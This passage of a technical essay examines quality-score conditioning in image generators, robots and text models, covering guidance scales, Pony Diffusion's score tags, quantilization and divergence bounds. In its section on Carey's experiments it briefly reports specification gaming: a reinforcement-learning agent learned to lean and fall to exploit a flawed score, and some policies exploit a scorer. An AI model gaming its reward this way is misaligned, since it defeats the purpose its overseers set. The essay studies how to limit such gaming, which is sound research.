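The first column is expected to rise, since a model asked for good pictures should stop producing typical ones. The second column is a fairer test, and it shows that 19 of the 26 adapters came closer to the best-rated real images than plain SDXL did. Six of the seven exceptions had an aesthetic score among their inputs, which suggests that asking for beauty moved the pictures towards a style of their own more than asking for technical quality did.

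All 26 adapters had a lower Inception Score than plain SDXL. *IQA-Adapter* attributes this partly to the extra detail, which makes the main object harder for a classifier to identify, and describes the differences as within the margin of error. But the range for the adapter trained on LAION-Aesthetics alone does not overlap with plain SDXL's. None of these figures measures how much the pictures for a single prompt vary, which a user would be most likely to notice.

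The effect on composition was small, and five adapters did slightly better than plain SDXL. Some adapters made more counting mistakes, probably because they added small details that turned into extra objects.

### How high to ask and how hard to push

A user of an image generator can request a higher score or enforce the same request more strongly. The two are easy to confuse because either can make a picture look more polished or make it look strange.

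Most diffusion models enforce a request through guidance. At each step, the model makes one noise prediction for the prompt and another for a comparison, which may be an empty prompt or a description of what the user doesn't want. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them. With a quality score added, Abud and colleagues write this as

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(z \mid c^-, q^-) + g\,\bigl[\epsilon(z \mid c, q) - \epsilon(z \mid c^-, q^-)\bigr]$$

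where z is the unfinished picture, ε is the predicted noise, c is the prompt, q is the requested score, and c⁻ and q⁻ are the comparison prompt and score. The factor g is the guidance scale. When g is 1, the comparison cancels out and the model simply conditions on the request. The researchers used 7.5.

An idealised example shows how far this can go. Suppose that colour saturation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that it averages 0 across all images and 1 among highly rated ones. Plain conditioning on a high rating gives pictures with an average saturation of 1. A guidance scale of 7.5 gives an average of 7.5, more saturated than practically any image in the training data. A much stricter request, for a class of images that average 2, would give an average of only 2 under plain conditioning. In this example, then, a mild request pushed hard ends up much further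 from normal than a strict one that isn't pushed at all. (Real pictures won't follow such a simple rule, and a saturation that high may not even be possible.)

The researchers could also set the comparison score, q⁻ = −δq. If scores are normally distributed, a request for 99th-percentile quality has a q of about 2.3. When δ is 0, the model compares that request with an image of average quality. When δ is 1, it compares the request with an image at about the 1st percentile, so the difference that g multiplies is much larger.

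| Setting | What it controls | Usual value in the study | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested score (q) | Which training images the model imitates | 99th percentile | Quality scores rose up to the highest value tested |
| Adapter strength (λ) | Weight of the score's attention layers | 0.5 | Gains stopped at about 0.75, with visible faults above 0.9 |
| Comparison gap (δ) | How bad the comparison image is | 0 or 0.3 | At 1, with λ also at 1, some pictures became over-stylised |
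| Guidance scale (g) | How far the sampler exaggerates the difference | 7.5 | Not varied |

Raising only the adapter strength too far made both the pictures and their scores worse, so a developer who watched the scores would have known to stop. When the comparison gap was strong as well, the model sometimes produced heavily stylised pictures that many quality models rated highly, although Abud and colleagues did not consider them better. They suggest that the adapter had found features that quality models rate highly even when trained on different data. If so, averaging several scorers would not have prevented the problem. This part of the evidence consists of example pictures and the researchers' own judgement, with no user study.

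In this experiment, the distortions came from enforcing the request too strongly. Someone who gets odd pictures from a quality tag can try a lower guidance scale or tag weight before concluding that the tag's top images are bad. If the pictures are still odd at very low settings, the training images behind the tag are a more likely cause.

### score_9

The best-known score tag in a released image model is `score_9`, from Pony Diffusion V6, a version of SDXL fine-tuned to draw cartoon, anime and animal characters. The model's creator, AstraliteHeart, explains the tag's origin in *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*.

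Early Pony models used votes from the image sites that supplied the training data. AstraliteHeart found that people voted for an image's content as well as its quality, so explicit images and certain favourite characters scored higher than their quality warranted. Votes also depended on an image's age, and scores weren't comparable across sites. A score of 100 might put an image in the top 1% on one site but be average on another.

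For V6, AstraliteHeart replaced the votes with personal ratings, spending weeks scoring about 20,000 images from 1 to 5. AstraliteHeart then trained a classifier to predict these ratings and ran it on the rest of the collection. The classifier's scores helped select 2.6 million training images from about 10 million and determined their quality tags.

This stopped explicit pictures from scoring higher because they were popular with voters, but it introduced a new bias, since `score_9` now reflected what the classifier had learned of one person's taste. PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6*, the model's official page, states that the ranking reflects personal preferences.

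The tags also had a technical flaw. In the previous version, `score_8` covered only images between 80% and 90% on the classifier's scale. AstraliteHeart wanted users to be able to ask for everything above 80%, so V6 gave the best images a string of six tags, from `score_9` and `score_8_up` down to `score_4_up`. The next group got `score_8, score_7_up` and so on down. The model learned to associate good pictures with the full string instead of what each part meant. By the time AstraliteHeart noticed, training was more than half finished. Users had to paste all six tags into their prompts, because `score_9` alone had a much weaker effect.

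Schmidhuber's "more than" commands had the same purpose, but in his scheme the same run could be relabelled with different thresholds. In V6, the best images always had the same six tags in the same order, so the model could not learn what any one of them meant alone. The labels described in the article also seem to contain an error, because they put `score_8_up` only on images that already had `score_9`. No model could have learned from those labels that the tag meant "80% and up".

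V6 also had no tags for really bad images, because AstraliteHeart left out everything below 4 to save on training costs. AstraliteHeart warns that putting the low tags in a negative prompt, which describes what to avoid, won't steer the model away from the worst pictures. The SDXL adapter, by contrast, learned from the full range of quality and could use a very low score as its comparison.

### Complaints about the Pony look

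Many users thought that the tags gave every picture the same look. Anima, a later anime-style generator from CircleStone Labs, also uses Pony's scores. In *Pony scoring system concerns*, shiboishi argues that the tags overpower artist names in an Anima prompt and ruin the shading a user wants. A lower tag such as `score_6` reduces the effect, according to shiboishi, but worsens anatomy or composition. Another user in the discussion had avoided Pony models altogether because of their look.

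*Pony Diffusion V6 XL Prompting Resources and Info*, a community guide, relays an observation that V6 leaned towards western-style art, particularly with the score tags, and less so at lower scores. AstraliteHeart accepts that the tags have some bias and suggests trying prompts without them when using an add-on trained on a particular artist's style.

These impressions come from people who chose to comment, and none of them compared pictures blind, but they are plausible. If the rater preferred a certain kind of shading, pictures with the top tag would be more likely to have it, and a model that had learned its data well would produce that shading when given the tag. In the SDXL experiment, which was more controlled, different quality models similarly shifted the pictures towards different styles when the adapter was strong.

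V6 may also have been unusually vulnerable because AstraliteHeart had removed artists' names from its captions. Without them, users had fewer ways to ask for a style that would compete with the one attached to the score. AstraliteHeart's *Towards Pony Diffusion V7* acknowledges that artists' names are a powerful way to control both quality and theme, and describes plans for a substitute.

V7 used about 1,800 style tags instead. AstraliteHeart's team trained a network to recognise artists from their pictures, used it to group similar pictures, and gave each group a tag that mixed several artists. The captions also described lighting, colour and medium at length. According to *Captioning and prompting primer for V7*, the score tags have little effect when a prompt includes these other descriptions, though they still bias the output towards attractive pictures.

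The scores' smaller role was only partly deliberate. The primer also warns that long descriptions can overpower the special tags, and describes this as a problem to correct in the next version. V7 shows that detailed captions can weaken a score tag, but not that the developer found high scores harmful.

In the discussion that shiboishi started, CircleStone Labs replied that it had randomly dropped the quality tags half of the time when training Anima, so that users could leave them out. This should make untagged prompts work well, but it doesn't change what a tag means when someone uses it. One user replied that the tags would still take up capacity in a small model.

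### "Masterpiece" and "trending on ArtStation"

Image models also respond to quality words that nobody defined as scores. AstraliteHeart explains that CLIP, a widely used network that matches images with captions, learned what "masterpiece" and "best quality" look like because people often use those words in captions. Each word works like a binary tag, except that caption writers applied it by their own standards.

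Some developers now define what the quality tags mean. Anima has one set of tags based on human scores, from "masterpiece" down to "worst quality", and another based on the Pony V7 classifier, from `score_9` to `score_1`. ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima Receives Turbo v1.0 and Aesthetic v1.0* (2026) recommends starting a prompt with "masterpiece, best quality, score_7, safe". With this prefix, the user requests the top of the first scale but a more moderate score on the second. The quality tags are optional in Anima's Aesthetic version, which has a more polished default style.

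The word "safe" in that prefix would help if the scores behind "masterpiece" had the bias AstraliteHeart found in site votes. Suppose a fifth of a site's images are explicit, and 5% of those get the top tag, compared with 1% of the others. Explicit images then make up 56% of the top group, and a prompt that asks only for a masterpiece will often produce one. Adding "safe" removes them, but the bias toward favourite characters remains unless the prompt also names the character. AstraliteHeart gives no figures for either bias, so their real sizes are unknown.

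Users of image generators add "trending on ArtStation" to their prompts hoping to get pictures like the popular ones on ArtStation, a website where artists display their work. Three of four user-written prompts that *IQA-Adapter* prints as examples contain the phrase, and the fourth mentions the site. The same prompts include "concept art", "digital art" and the names of illustrators, so users were asking for a genre as well as popularity.

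Any effect of the ArtStation phrase depends on the captions a model was trained on. If most captions that mentioned ArtStation described fantasy and game art, the phrase would bring in that style whether or not the pictures were popular. The SDXL study can't separate the effect of style from that of popularity, because every method received the same prompts, including the phrase.

In the study's closest measurement, the researchers added quality words to the prompt with extra weight. As the table above shows, this moved the pictures further from real images, including the best-rated tenth, than the main adapter did. The extra weight itself enforces a request more strongly, so the result doesn't show what the same words would do at normal weight.

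## Tests of more moderate conditioning

A user who distrusts an extreme request can ask for a lower score, such as the top 10% instead of the top 0.1%. Researchers have worked out how much harm such a request can do and tried several ways of building moderation into the tags.

### Sampling from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution that people have reason to trust, such as the actions a human would probably take. It ranks the actions by a proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A model that has perfectly learned a "top 10%" tag is a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and its training data as the trusted distribution.

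Let D(a) be the probability of an output a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. As with any request for a top fraction, no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this as Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If C(a) is the harm an output does, and is never negative, then

$$E_Q[C] = \sum_a Q(a)\,C(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,C(a) = \frac{E_D[C]}{q}$$

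Expected harm therefore rises at most tenfold for the top 10% and at most a thousandfold for the top 0.1%. If one forum post in 20,000 gives medical advice that costs a reader £10,000, the average harm is 50p per post. The average is at most £5 in the top 10%, but could be as high as £500 in the top 0.1%. The bound applies even when nobody knows which posts are harmful. According to MIRI, quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

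Carey states a version for quality. Suppose the score never understates an output's quality, and overstates it by k on average across ordinary outputs. The selected outputs then have an average quality of at least their average score minus k/q. The table assumes normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k = 0.01.

| Outputs kept | Average score | Largest possible overstatement | Guaranteed average quality |
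|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| Top 2.5% | 2.34 | 0.4 | 1.94 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.0 | −6.6 |

The guarantee is strongest near the top 2.5%, although actual quality could keep rising well beyond that point. It is weaker if the score understates the quality of some outputs, because underrated good posts can offset harmful ones in the average. If the score can understate quality without limit, as in the equal-variance normal model, there is no guarantee.

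Quantilization works only if ordinary outputs are safe enough. If 1% of them are harmful, the entire top 1% could be harmful. Good outputs must also be common enough, because quantilization can raise their frequency by at most a factor of 1/q. If one ordinary output in a million is a breakthrough, at most one in 100,000 outputs sampled from the top 10% will be a breakthrough.

Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A related problem occurs when a model writes a post in three paragraphs and picks each from the top tenth of possible continuations. Some complete posts could become 1,000 times as likely as before, the same limit as for a single request for the top 0.1%. Selecting whole posts is safer. For decisions made over many steps, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for quantilization.

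Carey tested quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human play, on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. Reinforcement learning taught the robot to lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks.

Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. Only the hopping quantilizer trained on the top 1% clearly beat it, and on the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Theory had predicted the best results in one of those two, a pinball game, which was the only task where the guarantee applied. A lack of examples may have contributed to the weak pinball result, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded games is about four games.

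### Limiting the shift with a correlation

Quantilization limits harm without using any information about how good the score is. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that uses the correlation r between score and quality across a base model's ordinary outputs. With U for the score and V for quality, as before, it says

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

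Here ΔU and ΔV are the changes in average score and average quality when a new policy replaces the base model, and each σ is a standard deviation under the base model. The χ² divergence is the average of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base model, taken over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. For a sample from the top fraction q, that ratio is always 1/q, so χ² is 9 for the top 10% and 999 for the top 0.1%.

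The square root is the most the average score could rise without any improvement in quality. The part of the score that is uncorrelated with quality has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), measured in standard deviations of the score. A shift with divergence χ² can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations. Any rise in the average score beyond the product of these two numbers must therefore come from better quality.

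| Request | χ² | Correlation needed to guarantee any improvement | Guaranteed change in quality if the correlation is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 9 | 0.81 | +1.3 |
| Top 1% | 99 | 0.96 | +1.3 |
| Top 0.1% | 999 | 0.994 | −1.1 |

These figures assume normally distributed scores and measure quality in standard deviations. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the worst error consistent with the correlation. In the equal-variance model, where the correlation is 0.71, the bound doesn't rule out a loss at the top 10%, although quality there rises by 1.24. If the bound is positive, a developer knows that quality has improved, but if it is negative, quality may have risen or fallen.

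The bound uses χ² because a limit on KL divergence is too loose when errors are heavy-tailed. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so greatly increasing the probability of a very rare output adds little to it. The earlier policy, which exploits a scorer 1% of the time using outputs that were originally one in a billion, has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

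For each of three measures, the next table shows how often another policy could produce an output that normally occurs once in a million if that policy is limited to the value that a top-10% request reaches.

| Limit | Value for a top-10% request | Most frequent use of the one-in-a-million output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest multiplication of any output's probability | 10 | 0.001% |
| χ² divergence | 9 | 0.3% |
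| KL divergence | 2.3 | 20% |

Russo proves the general rule behind the last two rows. If a rare output normally has probability δ, its largest permitted share falls in proportion to √δ under a χ² limit, but only in proportion to 1/log(1/δ) under a KL limit.

Another remedy is to cap the score, since Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Capping a forum's tag at 1,000 votes would make "at least 1,000" the highest possible request, and posts far above the cap would get the same tag as posts that just reached it.

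Laidlaw and colleagues tested χ² and KL penalties in reinforcement learning. They trained a language model on a small reward model's score and measured quality with a larger reward model. Quality started at 16.4 and fell to 9.2 when they trained without a penalty. It rose to 16.8 with the best KL penalty and to 16.9 with the best χ² penalty. Repeated KL runs varied by about 0.3, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that a penalty helps than that χ² works better than KL. In a simulation of pandemic policy, a KL penalty gave the best result.

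### Keeping the target within the data

Some extreme requests fail because the network's training data contained no such score. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) asked simulated robots for an expert's return even when the robots' training data came from much weaker agents. RvS, the simpler of the two methods they tested, averaged 64.6 across nine datasets, on a scale where an expert scores 100. On the HalfCheetah replay data it scored −0.4, no better than a robot that moved at random.

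Their remedy trains the network to handle unrealistic targets. They took the top 5% of episodes, raised the returns in their tags to random values at or above the highest on record, and trained the network to predict the same actions as before. The network thus learned to respond to an unrealistic target with behaviour like that in its best data. They also sampled high-return episodes more often during training. RvS's average rose to 76.5, and its score on the HalfCheetah replay data rose to 40.4. With more frequent sampling alone, performance still fell once the target exceeded the best recorded return.

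A simpler remedy is to replace any target above the recorded range with a fixed one inside it. Nguyen and colleagues compared several fixed targets for the Walker robot. The best was 80% of the highest recorded return on one dataset and 100% on the other two, so no single percentage suited all three. Many users also set a high target hoping that the agent will do better than its data, and a cap prevents this.

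Decision Transformer was less sensitive to unrealistic targets than RvS. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that, because the target was a separate token, the model's attention layers could ignore it when it was unrealistic. When they merged the target with the description of the robot's situation, performance fell sharply at high targets. Score tags are usually separate tokens in text models too, which might help explain why Hu and colleagues' model produced sensible answers when they requested a score of 5.0.

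A forum developer could copy the training remedy by giving the most popular posts random, higher vote counts. A request for 50,000 upvotes would then return posts like those in the top 5%. Users could no longer distinguish 5,000 votes from 50,000, and the method would do nothing about bad posts that are popular.

### Two-valued tags for robots

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a tag that allows only a mild request. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method, RECAP, which trains robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot attempts a task, and people record whether it succeeded. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action's advantage is how much better the next steps went than this network had predicted.

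The developers then add the words "Advantage: positive" to the robot's instructions if the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The robot learns from both kinds of action, and the developers request the positive kind when they use the robot. They always label human corrections positive. *DistAL* (2026) adapts the method and, like RECAP, sets the threshold so that 30% of labels are positive.

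The tag can raise the probability of any one action by a factor of at most 3.3. The effect can compound to a factor of about 170,000 over ten actions, so the conditioning is milder for each action than for the whole task. This compounding matters less here than on a forum, because the score ultimately depends on whether the robot did its job.

RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour in espresso making and the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. People judged success, so the measurements don't depend on the network that assigned the tags. The gains reflect the whole method, including new practice data and human corrections, not just the tags. Amin and colleagues also report that tagging did significantly better than a policy-gradient method trained on the same robot data, which is more direct evidence for the tag.

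They adjusted the threshold instead of using strong guidance, the technique that image generators use to exaggerate a request. They explain that strong guidance can push a robot's actions to the edge of its training data and make it behave aggressively. The disadvantage of a threshold is that users can't request a brilliant action separately from one that barely passes.

Unlike a raw score, an advantage also compares each result with what was expected in that situation. A forum could tag posts by how far they exceeded the usual votes for their community and time of day. This would reduce the credit for good timing, but a shocking story that got more votes than expected would still get the positive tag.

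### Several scores in place of one

SteerLM, a 2023 training method for language models, replaces the single score with several, such as ratings of helpfulness and humour. A user can then ask for a very helpful answer without also asking for a funny one.

The invented forum with 1% sensational posts shows how much this could help. Suppose each post has a second tag for sensationalism, and the user asks for a post that scores above 6 and isn't sensational. With accurate tags, average quality would be 3.15 instead of −0.81. But if the tagger missed one sensational post in ten, sensational posts would make up 68% of the results, and average quality would be 0.35. If it missed one in 100, they would make up 17%, and average quality would be 2.4. When the requested score is extreme, even a tagger that never mislabels ordinary posts has to catch nearly all the sensational ones.

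Several moderate requests can also combine into an extreme one. If three attributes are unrelated, only one output in 1,000 is in the top 10% for all of them, and with five attributes it is one in 100,000. If the attributes conflict, such outputs are even rarer. A user can reduce this problem by requesting high values only for the attributes that matter most and leaving the others at ordinary levels. The developer also has to pay for labels for every attribute.

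Abud and colleagues' image adapter with both a technical and an aesthetic score produced images closer to the best-rated real ones than their adapter with an aesthetic score alone. This is a little evidence that a second score can limit the effect of the first, but the comparison used image statistics, which are a weak measure of what people want.

### Choosing a target by independent judgement

To find a good target score, a developer can run a smaller version of the experiment proposed for forum posts, raising the requested score step by step and judging the output with a measure other than the one that produced the tag. If the tag comes from a reward model, human experts or tests of correctness are better than a second reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may share the first one's errors.

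The developer should stop raising the target when judged quality stops improving. If two targets do about equally well, the lower one is safer because it changes the output less. The developer should then retest the best target on fresh samples, because picking the best of several noisy averages is itself a case of regressional Goodhart.

Direct testing also requires less reviewing than the quantilizer bound to check for serious faults. If reviewers find no harmful outputs in n samples, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Using the bound, they would need to review about 300,000 ordinary samples and find no harm to conclude that the rate in the top 0.1% is below 1%. Finding no harm in 300 samples from the top 0.1% would support the same conclusion. Testing works only if reviewers can recognise the harm, whereas the bound on expected harm holds for any fault, even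 one nobody has thought of.

People can read text samples before anyone publishes them. Nguyen and colleagues object to tuning a robot's target this way because testing each value requires live trials, and their methods are meant for settings where such trials are expensive or dangerous.

The average rating isn't always the right thing to maximise. The next table covers the forum with sensational posts again. Here a post is excellent if its quality is above 3.09, as it is for one in 1,000 ordinary posts.

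| Score requested | Average quality | Share that are excellent | Drafts to read for each excellent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 1.25 | 1.1% | 90 |
| Above 3.25 | 1.54 | 4.5% | 22 |
| Above 4 | 1.30 | 8.3% | 12 |
| Above 5 | 0.09 | 8.4% | 12 |
| Above 6 | −0.81 | 2.4% | 41 |

Average quality is highest when the user asks for a score above about 3.25, so that request suits someone who publishes the first draft, although fewer than one in 20 of the posts it returns are excellent. Asking for a score above 4 is better for a user who reads the drafts and can recognise an excellent one, but more than a quarter of the drafts will be sensational and need to be thrown away.
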